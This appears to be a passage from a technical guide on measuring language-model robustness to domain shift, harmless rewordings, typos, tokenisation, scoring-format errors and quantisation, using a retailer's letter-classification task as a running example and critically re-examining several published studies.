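An average can hide a domain in which the model is unusable. If the model gets 95% of letters from suppliers and landlords right but only 60% of letters from regulators, the average over the three kinds is 83%, which looks acceptable. The worst-domain score is the lowest accuracy in any domain tested, here 60%. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses it for a satellite-image task, scoring each model by its accuracy in the world region where it does worst.

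Unlike the average, the worst-domain score is biased downward, because the lowest of several scores is likely to be low partly by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 85% in each of seven domains, and the retailer tests it on 130 letters from each. The standard error of each score is about 3 points, and the lowest of the seven scores will on average be about 81%. With more domains, it would be lower still. Two models' worst scores are therefore comparable only if both models were given the same tests. If a model scores surprisingly badly in one domain, it should be retested there on new items before anyone rejects it for that score.

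### Accuracy on the line

Drops in accuracy are hard to compare across models because in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy tend to rise together. Miller and colleagues plotted accuracy on a standard test against accuracy on a shifted one for more than 3,000 image models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. On many pairs of tests, the points fell almost exactly on a line. A line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models for the ImageNet replication, and 98.4% among 162 models for satellite photographs taken in later years. Accuracy still fell on the shifted tests, but by a predictable amount. Longer training, more training data of the same kind or different settings only moved a model along the line.

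The pattern is clearest when both axes use a probit scale. This scale replaces each accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and so stretches out the crowded region near 100%. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line would appear there. Suppose each input is a point in a space with d dimensions, and the two classes are clouds centred on μ and −μ with Gaussian noise of size σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy

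aᵢₙ = Φ(θ·μ / (σ|θ|))

Now let the shift multiply the centres by α and the noise by γ, and also move the centres slightly in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to θ, so that last change hardly matters. The rest gives

Φ⁻¹(aₒᵤₜ) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(aᵢₙ)

which is a line with slope α/γ, the same for every linear classifier. With a slope of 0.7, models that score 60%, 90% and 99% in-domain should score about 57%, 81.5% and 95% out-of-domain. Their gaps are 3, 8.5 and 4 points, although all three lie on the same line and none is more robust than another. Comparing their gaps would suggest differences that aren't there.

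### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness to deal with this problem. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and fitted a curve β to the 78 that had ordinary training. β(aᵢₙ) is the shifted-test accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with in-domain accuracy aᵢₙ. The effective robustness of a model is

ρ = aₒᵤₜ − β(aᵢₙ)

so a model on the line has a value of zero, and a positive value means it does better in the new domain than its in-domain score predicts. Most methods that were supposed to make models robust had little or no effect on natural shifts by this measure. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data, and even that did not always help.

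A model can have high effective robustness and still perform poorly. Taori and colleagues found that models trained to withstand adversarial images scored on average 6.7 points above expectation on a test built from video frames. But for one common architecture, this training lowered accuracy on the same test by an average of 8.5 points. The expected score also fell, because in-domain accuracy dropped even further. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the change in out-of-domain accuracy that a method causes, which they call relative robustness. This is a different measure from the relative gap.

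### Where the line breaks down

Effective robustness is meaningful only if models' in-domain and out-of-domain accuracies fall near a line, and for some shifts they don't. Miller and colleagues tested models that detect tumours in tissue images on slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy in-domain scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. When they added random noise to images, the line explained only 44% of the variation. When the noise had the same statistical structure as the images, it explained 93%, as their simple model predicts. An evaluator can't tell in advance whether the line will hold for a move from emails to letters.

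Differences in training data are a more serious problem when comparing downloaded models. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. It used the ImageNet replication as the shifted test for both groups. The YFCC models generally seemed more robust when ImageNet was the in-domain test, but the ImageNet models mostly seemed more robust when a YFCC test was used instead. A model scores lower on an in-domain test that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts a lower out-of-domain score, which the model easily beats.

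Shi and colleagues' remedy is to use one in-domain test for each set of training data and predict the out-of-domain score from both. With in-domain accuracies a₁ and a₂, the prediction is

logit(β) = w₁ logit(a₁) + w₂ logit(a₂) + b

where logit(a) = ln(a/(1 − a)) and a regression supplies w₁, w₂ and b. In a comparison of models trained on ImageNet with models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, this cut the ImageNet models' average advantage on one shifted test from 3.9 points to 0.6. Nearly all of the apparent robustness had come from the choice of reference test.

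The remedy requires knowing what each model was trained on, which most developers of mid-size models don't disclose. If one developer's model seems more robust than another's relative to a public benchmark, its training data may have contained less material like that benchmark. Effective robustness is a safer measure for comparing versions of one base model, such as the same weights fine-tuned with different methods.

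Language models do follow a line relating in-domain to out-of-domain performance in at least one task, question answering. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested over 350 models of 11 million to 175 billion parameters. Their in-domain test was SQuAD, a set of reading questions about Wikipedia articles, and they averaged out-of-domain performance over 15 other datasets, including product reviews, news and medical articles. Fully fine-tuned models followed a common trend. Models given only a prompt, with or without a few examples, were well above that trend. Giving GPT-type models more fine-tuning examples, from 16 up to 1,024, reduced their effective robustness.

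Awadalla and colleagues conclude that prompted models are more robust. However, the models that got no examples had not trained on SQuAD, so Shi and colleagues' objection applies to them. The raw scores are easier to interpret. The best fine-tuned model beat the best model that learned from examples in its prompt by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other sets. So fine-tuning didn't make the best model worse in new domains, but its large gain on SQuAD didn't carry over either. The retailer should therefore run the original model, with a good prompt, on the same letters as its fine-tuned version, because the months of work on emails may have gained it nothing there.

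### One training set and seven new ones

A model that does well in one new domain may not do well in another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is performing" follows from "A man is playing a guitar on stage". They fine-tuned four sizes of Meta's OPT (2022), with up to 30 billion parameters, and three sizes of AllenAI's OLMo2 (2024), with up to 32 billion. Each model learned from 128 examples from either SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, or MNLI, which covers ten genres of speech and writing. The researchers then tested it on the other dataset and six more. They removed sentence pairs labelled neutral, so the answer is always yes or no and chance accuracy is 50%.

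The results after training on SNLI illustrate all the measures. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three fine-tuning runs. The expected score on each of the other sets comes from a straight line fitted to the four OPT models, which predicts accuracy on that set from accuracy on SNLI.

| Test set | OPT-30B | OLMo2-32B | Expected for OLMo2-32B | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
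| SNLI (in-domain) | 96.1 | 98.0 | – | – |
| MNLI: ten genres | 86.0 | 84.1 | 93.3 | −9.2 |
| SciTail: science exams | 76.8 | 60.7 | 79.1 | −18.4 |
| RTE: general | 70.7 | 70.9 | 73.0 | −2.1 |
| HANS: defeats simple word-matching | 58.8 | 66.7 | 62.9 | +3.8 |
| ANLI: written to fool models | 53.0 | 65.4 | 54.6 | +10.8 |
| PAWS: misleading paraphrases | 49.7 | 69.6 | 48.5 | +21.1 |
| WNLI: pronouns | 52.0 | 73.9 | 51.7 | +22.2 |
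| Average of the seven | 63.9 | 70.2 | 66.2 | +4.0 |
| Worst of the seven | 49.7 | 60.7 | – | – |
| Chance | 50.0 | 50.0 | – | – |

OLMo2-32B is better on every summary measure. Its absolute gap is 27.8 points, against 32.2 for OPT-30B, and its relative gap is 28%, against 34%. Counting only points above chance, it loses 58% of its in-domain performance, while OPT-30B loses 70%. However, testing on SciTail alone would have favoured OPT-30B by 16 points, and testing on PAWS alone would have favoured OLMo2-32B by 20.

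OPT-30B's results look weaker when compared with chance. Its score of 49.7% on PAWS was no better than random guessing, and it was close to chance on WNLI and ANLI too. Its average of 63.9% therefore combines some real success on four datasets with almost none on the other three.

The last column is only an illustration. Four points are far too few to establish a line, and the OPT models' SNLI scores run only from 94.2% to 96.1%, so reaching 98.0% means extending the line by the full width of that range. The scores also vary between fine-tuning runs, by several points on MNLI. Using a logit scale would change the MNLI and PAWS results by less than half a point, but it wouldn't make the line more reliable. OPT and OLMo2 also have different training data, which Shi and colleagues warn about. The pattern is still instructive, because the effective robustness values range from −18 to +22 points,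 and their average of 4 describes none of the seven sets well.

The same experiment shows that the gap can mislead, because it can widen while out-of-domain performance improves. After 32 SNLI examples, OLMo2-32B scored 67.7% in-domain and averaged 55.9% on the other sets, a gap of 11.8 points. With 128 examples, the model had learned the task and its out-of-domain average had risen by 14 points, but the gap had more than doubled to 27.8 points.

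### Partial correlation

In a table like this, better models tend to do better on most sets, so success on one set looks like a good sign for the others. Boglioni and colleagues tested whether any connection remains after controlling for in-domain performance, using partial correlations calculated within each model's fine-tuning.

1. Save the model at many points during fine-tuning. At each of these checkpoints, measure its accuracy in-domain and on every other test set.
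2. For each other test set, fit a curve that predicts accuracy on that set from in-domain accuracy.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual score at every checkpoint. The remainder, or residual, is the effective robustness of that checkpoint on that set.
4. Take two test sets and calculate the ordinary correlation between their residuals.

Suppose in-domain accuracy at four checkpoints is 60, 70, 80 and 90%. Accuracy is 52, 53, 58 and 67% on test A, and 49, 55, 59 and 61% on test B. The raw correlation between A and B is 0.85, because both improve during training. Straight lines fitted against in-domain accuracy predict 50, 55, 60 and 65% for A, and 50, 54, 58 and 62% for B. The residuals are +2, −2, −2 and +2 for A, and −1, +1, +1 and −1 for B. The model therefore does worse than predicted on B whenever it does better than predicted on A, and the partial correlation, controlling for in-domain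 accuracy, is −1.

Measuring correlations within one model's training also holds model size constant, whereas correlations across many models would include its effect. Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern. The same two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a strong negative one for another. Using larger models or a different training set did not consistently strengthen the correlations. After training on MNLI, for instance, the partial correlation between RTE and PAWS was −0.99 for OLMo2-7B, −0.93 for OLMo2-13B and +0.29 for OLMo2-32B.

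The version in the Findings of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2026), adds a newer model, SmolLM 3B. After training on SNLI, it averaged 71.9% on the seven sets, slightly above the much larger OLMo2-32B, and its worst score was 62.6%. It also had higher average partial correlations than OPT-2.7B. Boglioni and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models generalise more stably, but one model is limited evidence for that. All 21 of SmolLM's correlations were positive after training on MNLI, but 9 were negative after training on SNLI.

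The two versions also disagree about the choice of curve. The 2025 version says that it had only a minor impact. The 2026 version says that it matters, and reports that a flexible curve explained an average of 62% of the variation in out-of-domain accuracy, against 45% for a straight line. The published correlations support the later view. For OPT-30B trained on SNLI, the partial correlation between MNLI and WNLI is +0.75 with the flexible curve and −0.59 with the straight line. HANS and ANLI are the most consistent pair, with a positive correlation in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and training set when the flexible curve is used. With straight lines, however, their correlation is negative for all four OPT models trained on MNLI.

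These reversals weaken the finding somewhat. Some of the disorder may come from the method instead of the models. Scores near chance add to it, because a guessing model's residuals are mostly noise. A model that shifts from answering "yes" to answering "no" could also gain on one set and lose on another without getting better or worse at inference. The experiment shows that nobody has established a link between success in different new domains that is reliable enough to let one test set stand in for the rest, but it doesn't prove that no link exists.

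The evidence is also narrow, covering a single task with yes-or-no answers. Boglioni and colleagues say that other tasks lack suitable collections of test sets. OPT and OLMo2 are old for mid-size models, and neither experiment included models with more than 32 billion parameters or models that write out long reasoning before answering. All eight datasets are public and may have appeared in the models' pretraining data. The researchers checked for contamination, but the results were mostly inconclusive. They argue that the models had at least not memorised the test sets outright, since the scores would then be much higher, but semantic duplicates could still have raised scores on some sets more than others.

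### What to report

The retailer should test on several kinds of letter that differ in more than one way, such as sender, subject and format, and should publish the score for each. In one experiment, seven sets were enough to reverse the ranking of two models, so a single set of solicitors' letters can't represent legal correspondence in general. If the budget allows only 400 labelled letters, 100 of each of four kinds are usually better than 400 of one kind, although each score will then be uncertain by at least 7 points either way.

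The retailer should report the worst score, with its margin of error, alongside the average. If it knows what share of its post each kind of letter makes up, it should weight the average by those shares. It should leave the worst score unweighted, because a rare kind of letter may well be the kind where a mistake does the most harm.

Every table should also include the chance level and, for unbalanced data, the score from always giving the most common answer. In an ordinary week, 95% of the retailer's emails are routine, so a program that marks every email routine is 95% accurate but finds no urgent ones. A model with 96% accuracy on those emails and 84% on a balanced set of letters hasn't necessarily got worse. The retailer should balance both sets in the same way, or score urgent and routine messages separately, before calculating any gap.

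Measuring a fine-tuned model's performance in a new domain takes more than one training run, because results can vary widely between runs. After training on 128 MNLI examples, OLMo2-32B averaged 81.8% on SNLI, plus or minus 24.8 points across three runs. A retailer that fine-tuned once could have ended up with an excellent model or a poor one, and its test results would apply only to that model.

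## Testing whether harmless changes alter the answers

Suppose one solicitor writes "Payment is due by Friday" and another writes "You must pay by Friday". If the retailer's model marks the first letter urgent and the second routine, at least one answer is wrong, but a test with only one of the wordings may not reveal the error. A perturbation test runs the model on several versions of each item that differ only in ways that should not affect the answer. Es-Sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) give the principle behind such tests in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*. If a model really reasons, its accuracy should hold when a change preserves the meaning and fall only when the problem's structure gets harder.

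In published tests, rewording mathematics problems lowers the scores of models with about 30 billion parameters by 2 or 3 points on average. Replacing words with synonyms lowers mid-size models' scores on a general-knowledge exam by 8 to 10 points, although some of the replacements changed the meaning of the question. Models with more than about 8 billion parameters are not clearly more robust to these changes than models with 7 or 8 billion. Some of the largest drops occur because the scoring program fails to find the model's answer.

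### Building equivalent versions

| Change | Example | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "We await payment" → "Your payment has not arrived" | Every fact, condition and deadline |
| Names and setting | A landlord in Leeds → a landlord in Hull | Anything that affects the answer, such as which law applies |
| Numbers | A debt of £300 → a debt of £450 | The method of solution (the answer may change) |
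| Option order | "Urgent or routine?" → "Routine or urgent?" | The options |
| Answer format | One word → a sentence ending in that word | The information requested |
| Typing errors | "payment" → "paymnet" | A reader can still recover every word |
| Tokenisation | "time" as one token → "t" and "ime" | The text, character for character |

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) changed vocabulary and syntax separately, which makes it easier to trace a fall in accuracy to its cause. For vocabulary, they had Llama 3.3 70B replace words with synonyms and list each replacement. For syntax, they used a parser to find the subject, object and other parts of the main clause. Fixed rules then determined which rearrangements were possible, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, and Llama rewrote the sentence.

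Changing the numbers in a problem takes more work because the correct answer changes too. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) automates the process. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. A model first extracts the formula, April + April/divisor, and a program checks that 48 and 2 give the known answer of 72. The model then proposes new values, 30 and 5, and the program recomputes the answer as 36. Finally, the model lists the exact edits needed, such as replacing "half as many" with "a fifth as many", and the program makes only those edits.

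*MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) changed the wording, setting and variable names of math problems while keeping the numbers and the answer. The researchers started from 130 high-school-level problems, half from the MATH benchmark and half from other past competitions. Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote two new versions of every problem, and the researchers checked all 520 by hand. Because each version combined these changes, the results can't separate their effects.

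### Checking that the difficulty has not changed

Even a hand-checked rewording can change a problem. In an example from Kirtane and colleagues, two dog walkers gain or exchange dogs, and the ratio of their pay "would be the same" under either of two changes. The reworded version is about book collectors, and the ratio of their books "would remain the same" under either change. This most naturally means that the current ratio does not change, which is possible only if nobody gains or gives away any books. The problem rules that out.

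This probably affected the design of the benchmark. The researchers tested types of rewording on a single problem, apparently this one, and chose the type on which strong models did worst. OpenAI's o1-mini solved the original and the two versions that kept "would be the same" in all five runs, but it failed every run of the two versions with "would remain the same". Most of the final benchmark still seems sound, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 96.3% of the rewordings and 96.1% of the originals. If many rewordings were broken, a strong model should have done worse on them.

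Replacing words with synonyms causes a similar problem. In a question about Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation that Kostić and colleagues print, the replacements change the correct answer from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", which is not the theory's name. A psychology student might well hesitate too. Some of the measured loss therefore reflects missing technical terms, even though Llama was instructed to preserve them.

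In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) included changes that clearly alter the task. In one set of questions, they replaced the correct option with "None of these", so the model had to reject every other option instead of recognising the right one. In another example, they changed a request for two different answers to a request for four. These are reasonable tests, but a lower score on them isn't evidence that a model is sensitive to harmless changes.

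Two people who have not seen the original questions can answer a sample of both the original and altered versions. If they do worse on the altered ones, the difficulty has changed. A much stronger model can answer the rest, and a person can read every item on which it fails only the altered version. Control questions can test the component skills separately. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun et al., 2026) used such controls for a short problem: Alice has N brothers and M sisters, so how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Models that failed this problem could usually count Alice's siblings or the girls in the family, so trouble with numbers or family terms did not explain their failures.

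Strict checks also change which problems remain in the sample. In their audit, Barker and colleagues kept 94% of the candidate problems from MAWPS, a set of short arithmetic problems, but only 39% of those from GSM8K, whose problems are longer and more varied. The GSM8K problems they kept were the ones that were easy to convert, and may not represent the rest.

### Average drop, perturbation spread and consistency

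Let a₀ be accuracy on the original test and a₁ to aₖ accuracy on k changed versions. The average drop is

a₀ − (a₁ + … + aₖ)/k

and the perturbation spread is the highest of the scores minus the lowest. Consistency is the share of items that get the same answer in every version. If the changes alter the correct answer, as new numbers do, the share of items that the model gets right in every version is the better measure.

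The average drop can hide large differences between versions. Nezhurina and colleagues ran each version of the Alice problem at least 30 times. GPT-4 was right 48% of the time overall, but almost never when Alice had four sisters and one brother, and almost always when she had four brothers and one sister. Those two versions also differ in whether the sisters or the brothers are mentioned first, so the numbers of siblings may not be the only cause of the gap.

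Consistency can reveal instability that the other two measures miss. Suppose the retailer has four versions of 130 letters. The model always gets 100 letters right and 10 wrong, and on the other 20 it is equally likely to be right or wrong each time. Its expected accuracy is 84.6% on every version, so there is no average drop. Chance alone produces a spread of about 3.5 points. But the model is right on all four versions of only about 78% of the letters, and about 13% get different answers in different versions.

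A spread of 3.5 points is therefore no evidence that wording affects this model's answers. Spread also tends to grow with the number of versions, so spreads, like worst-domain scores, are comparable only on the same set. The retailer can find out how much of the spread is noise by running the unchanged letters four times and calculating the same measures. If the model runs without randomness, the retailer can instead make trivial edits, such as adding an extra space.

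For a comparison of two versions, McNemar's test uses the items on which the result changes. If b items are right only in the original and c only in the new version, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level when b + c is not too small. With b = 10 and c = 1 it is 7.4. A low b + c also indicates a stable model, whereas the average drop depends only on b − c.

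### Rewording and model size

Of the 34 models Kirtane and colleagues tested, 28 did worse on the rewordings. The average loss was 2.5 points, and Qwen3-32B fell from 89.2% to 84.8%. The researchers conclude that robustness improves with size up to the 30-billion-parameter class and only marginally after that, but their results for the 29 open models don't support the upper part of that range.

| Parameters | Models | Average drop (points) | Range of changes |
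|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 billion | 5 | 4.7 | −11.5 to +3.2 |
| About 4 billion | 5 | 3.2 | −6.1 to +1.9 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 8 | 1.5 | −6.1 to +2.8 |
| About 15 billion | 4 | 1.7 | −3.1 to +0.3 |
| 30 to 33 billion | 6 | 2.4 | −5.1 to −0.7 |
| 70 billion | 1 | 1.5 | – |

The average drop shrinks as models grow to about 8 billion parameters, but not beyond that. One of the eight models in the 7-to-8-billion class, Llama 3.1 8B, solved only 21% of the original problems, so its score had little room to fall. Without it, the average drop for that class is 2.1 points, close to the 2.4 for the 30-to-33-billion class. The open 70-billion class has only one model, too few to establish a trend.

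Sampling error is large too. Qwen3-32B solved 116 of the 130 originals and 441 of the 520 rewordings. Treating the two scores as independent gives the 4.4-point drop a margin of error of about 6 points. A paired analysis, with the four rewordings of each problem as one cluster, would probably narrow that margin. The models also chose tokens partly at random, so some answers would have changed on a second run of the originals. The evidence that rewording lowers scores comes from the agreement among models, not from any single row.

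Contamination could cause such drops, since a model may have memorised the original wording. Here, though, the six models with 30 to 33 billion parameters lost about as much on the competition problems (2.2 points) as on the MATH problems (2.7 points).

### Synonyms, syntax and prompt templates

Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, while rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.6. The difference was smaller on SQuAD, scored with a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers, where synonyms lowered the score by 3.4 points and rearrangement by 2.7.

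On MMLU, larger models lost more points when words were replaced with synonyms, and the drop had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of model size. Kostić and colleagues interpret this as a sign that larger models can be more fragile. But small models score closer to the 25% expected from guessing, so they have fewer points to lose. The last column below therefore gives the drop as a share of the points above chance.

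| Model | MMLU accuracy | Drop with synonyms (points) | Share of points above chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0 | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | 8.7 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5 | 9.5 | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77.2 | 8.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 16% |

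On this measure, larger Llama and Qwen models are somewhat steadier than small ones, and the Gemma models hardly differ. Large models therefore appear fragile mostly because of the choice of measure. On SQuAD and on AMEGA, a set of open-ended clinical questions, larger models tended to lose less even in raw points. Very small models account for much of that trend on SQuAD, where replacing words with synonyms lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 3.4 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by 3.5.

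Kostić and colleagues also call leaderboards brittle, which is too strong for their results. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. It was 0.98 or higher on MMLU and between 0.87 and 0.93 on the other tests. Even at 0.87, only about 16 of the 253 pairs of models changed places. Some models did move several positions, such as GPT-OSS-120b, which rose from 14th to 9th on SQuAD after the sentences were rearranged. A lead of a point or two is therefore a poor reason to choose one model over another.

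The prompt template can affect answers far more than the wording of the question. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested ten instruction-tuned models of 1 to 7.6 billion parameters on five benchmarks and measured perturbation spread over four prompts: a plain one, one with the instruction moved, one with three worked examples and one with no explicit instruction. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the spread was 8 points for Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and 50 points for Mistral 7B.

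The correlation between size and spread ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across the five benchmarks, and none was statistically significant. With only ten models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the results can't rule out a moderate effect of size. They do show that size is a poor substitute for measuring the spread, at least among small models. The retailer should try several prompt templates on every candidate before comparing their scores, since a template that suits one model may greatly lower another's score.

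### Drops measured from the wrong baseline

Barker and colleagues report that changing the numbers in GSM8K problems lowered the accuracy of Gemma 4 31B by 25.8 percentage points, DeepSeek-R1 70B by 19.4 and GPT-OSS 120B by 12.2. These figures are misleading because the researchers altered only problems that GPT-OSS had solved, then measured every model's drop from 100%, although the other two models had not solved all of the original problems.

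Gemma solved 1,627 of the 2,000 original problems, so it solved at most 86% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved. If the 732 problems that remained after the audit are typical of those 1,885, Gemma's fall to 74.2% is a loss of at most 12 points, and DeepSeek's loss is at most 7. On MAWPS, Gemma scored 94.5% on the full set of originals and 98.3% on the altered problems, but the method turns this apparent gain into a reported drop of 1.7 points.

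The GPT-OSS figure has a subtler bias. The model solved some problems by luck and might have failed them on a second attempt, even with the same numbers. The remedy for all three models is to run each one several times on both the original and altered versions of the same problems, then compare its scores on the two versions.

### Typing errors and tokenisation

Kodavali and Singh put typing errors into 10%, 30% and 50% of the words in exam questions and tested 12 models of up to 14 billion parameters. On MMLU, accuracy fell as errors increased, and Phi-3.5-mini's fell most, by 10.6%. Results on the other exams were mixed, and some small models improved slightly. The study found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much the errors affected its accuracy.

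These losses are surprisingly small compared with the result of Suresh and colleagues, who found that typos in only 5% of words lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on the same exam by nearly 16 points. The two experiments made the errors and ran the test differently, and their results are so far apart that neither loss rate may hold in other settings. The retailer would do better to collect real misspellings from its own post and insert those.

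A typing error also changes how the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, splits a word. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) isolated this effect by keeping the text the same but giving the model a different valid split, chosen at random. Across 27 languages and six tasks, Llama 3.1 8B lost 24% of its score on average, Qwen3-8B 11% and Gemma 3 12B 10%. Losses were generally larger in languages whose words the tokeniser already breaks into many pieces. On one task, most of the loss remained when the researchers compared only splits of nearly equal length, so longer inputs were not the main cause.

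Moving from Qwen3-8B to the larger Qwen3-14B reduced the loss slightly on all four tasks tested, for example from 12.0% to 10.8% on question answering. This comparison covers only two models from one family, both much smaller than most mid-size models.

Ordinary users never trigger this problem directly, because the tokeniser always splits the same text in the same way. It can arise when someone trims a model's vocabulary to save memory or replaces the tokeniser to suit another language. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English questions split in many different ways, which raised its accuracy on random splits from 71.8% to 74.8%. Accuracy on normal splits rose slightly more, from 78.3% to 81.8%, so the model got better at the task but remained as sensitive to tokenisation.

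### Instruction tuning and reasoning training

The evidence that instruction tuning makes a model more robust is weak. Kodavali and Singh found that instruction-tuned models were more robust than base models on altered versions of IFEval, a test of following exact instructions. But base models are already poor at following instructions, and some of the alterations made the task harder. Kostić and colleagues did not compare any instruction-tuned model with its own base model.

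Training a model to reason raises its accuracy but does not remove its sensitivity to harmless changes. Nezhurina and colleagues tested models on three problems related to the Alice problem. Most reasoning models of 32 billion parameters were right 30–60% of the time, while even the largest conventional models were right less than 20% of the time. The reasoning models' scores still varied widely between versions of a problem that differed only in their numbers and the order of the facts.

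Models of the same size could also get very different scores. On the version about Alice's friends, s1.1-32B was right 69.8% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B 0.3%, although the DeepSeek model scored higher on three much harder exams. A model that always left Alice out of the count would get a score like the second one. It would also have no perturbation spread, so spread and consistency are meaningful only alongside accuracy.

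Kirtane and colleagues write that Qwen's "Thinking" models, which always reason at length, generally lose more from rewording than their ordinary counterparts. The results for two pairs of models disagree, so they don't establish a pattern. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the Thinking model loses 5.1 points and the ordinary one 1.1, but with Qwen3-4B, the Thinking model loses 2.8 points and the ordinary one 5.2.

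### Format failures that look like reasoning failures

A scoring program has to find the answer in the model's output. If a new prompt changes where the answer appears, measured accuracy can collapse even though the model still answers correctly. Karmakar and Chatterjee showed this with the four-option questions in ARC-Challenge. Their scoring program looked first for the answer letter at the start of the output. When they asked five models to think step by step and give the letter on the last line, the outputs began with words such as "Let" or "First", and the program marked most of them wrong.

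They then scored the same outputs in two other ways. The first used a program to search the text for phrases such as "the correct answer is". The second added "Final answer:" to the output and made the model supply a single letter. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Step by step, first character | Step by step, text search | Step by step, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
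| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.1 | 9.8 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2 | 18.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.5 | 19.8 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.3 | 12.8 | 74.8 | 76.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.7 | 10.4 | 71.0 | 89.6 |

Nearly all of the loss disappeared. The text search did badly on Qwen because some of the model's outputs repeated a letter until they hit the length limit. All these models are small, but a larger model would have scored no better with a program that reads the answer from the wrong place.

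A score well below chance is a good warning sign, because a model that is only guessing will not score that low. In the same experiments, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a spread of 92 points on SST-2, which has two possible answers, so its worst score was at most 8%. Either the model reversed its labels on that prompt or, more likely, the scoring program failed to find the answer in its reasoning.

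A score that rises after a harmful change is another warning sign. When Ghosh and Jyothi scrambled the tokenisation, Qwen3-4B appeared to get 27% better on one multiple-choice test. It had scored only 26% with the normal tokenisation because it was not following the instructions, so Ghosh and Jyothi rightly treat the result as meaningless.

Length limits cause similar errors. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that their programs may have counted some truncated or badly formatted outputs as wrong. This could help explain why Gemma 4 31B scored only 81% on the original GSM8K problems, while Kirtane and colleagues measured 95% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B on similar school mathematics.

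The retailer should save every full output and separately count right answers, wrong answers, and outputs with no readable answer. It should also read a sample of the last group. A format failure still matters if the mailroom software needs a one-word label and the model writes a paragraph. But a clearer prompt or a forced choice between two labels may fix that in an afternoon, whereas a model that misunderstands letters needs replacing or retraining.

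### Quantisation

Quantisation changes the model instead of the input. In a simple scheme, a group of weights shares one scale s, and the computer stores each weight w as the whole number

q = round(w/s)

and uses s·q in its place, so the error is at most s/2. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.35. With 4 bits and whole numbers from −7 to 7, s is 0.05, and a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10. With 8 bits and whole numbers from −127 to 127, the same weight becomes 0.121. One unusually large weight makes s larger and so makes every other weight in its group less precise, which is why practical methods use small groups or treat large weights separately.

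Quantisation saves considerable memory. Qwen3-32B needs about 66 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 33 at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits, plus a little for the scales. Many organisations run quantised models without deliberately choosing to. For example, Inkling 2 Mini would take up 53 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but its download is 20 gigabytes, or about 6 bits per parameter.

Published scores often come from models run at a different precision from the one an organisation will use. Karmakar and Chatterjee ran everything at 16 bits, so their spreads may not hold for 4-bit copies. Barker and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 70B on a machine with 97 gigabytes of accelerator memory, although the model needs about 141 gigabytes at 16 bits. They must have either quantised it or kept part of it in slower memory, and only quantising would be likely to affect its answers.

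A loss measured on short English questions may not apply to other work. Rounding is most likely to change a token when the model's first choice barely beats the second, which is probably more common in languages and subjects that were rare in training. Longer answers also give rounding more chances to cause a serious error. If this happens at one token in 10,000, an answer of 100 tokens has a 1% chance of containing such an error, and a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance. These figures are only illustrative, since a reasoning model may notice and correct a mistake. Long inputs also expose more tokens to rounding errors, especially if the system quantises its stored record of earlier tokens as well.

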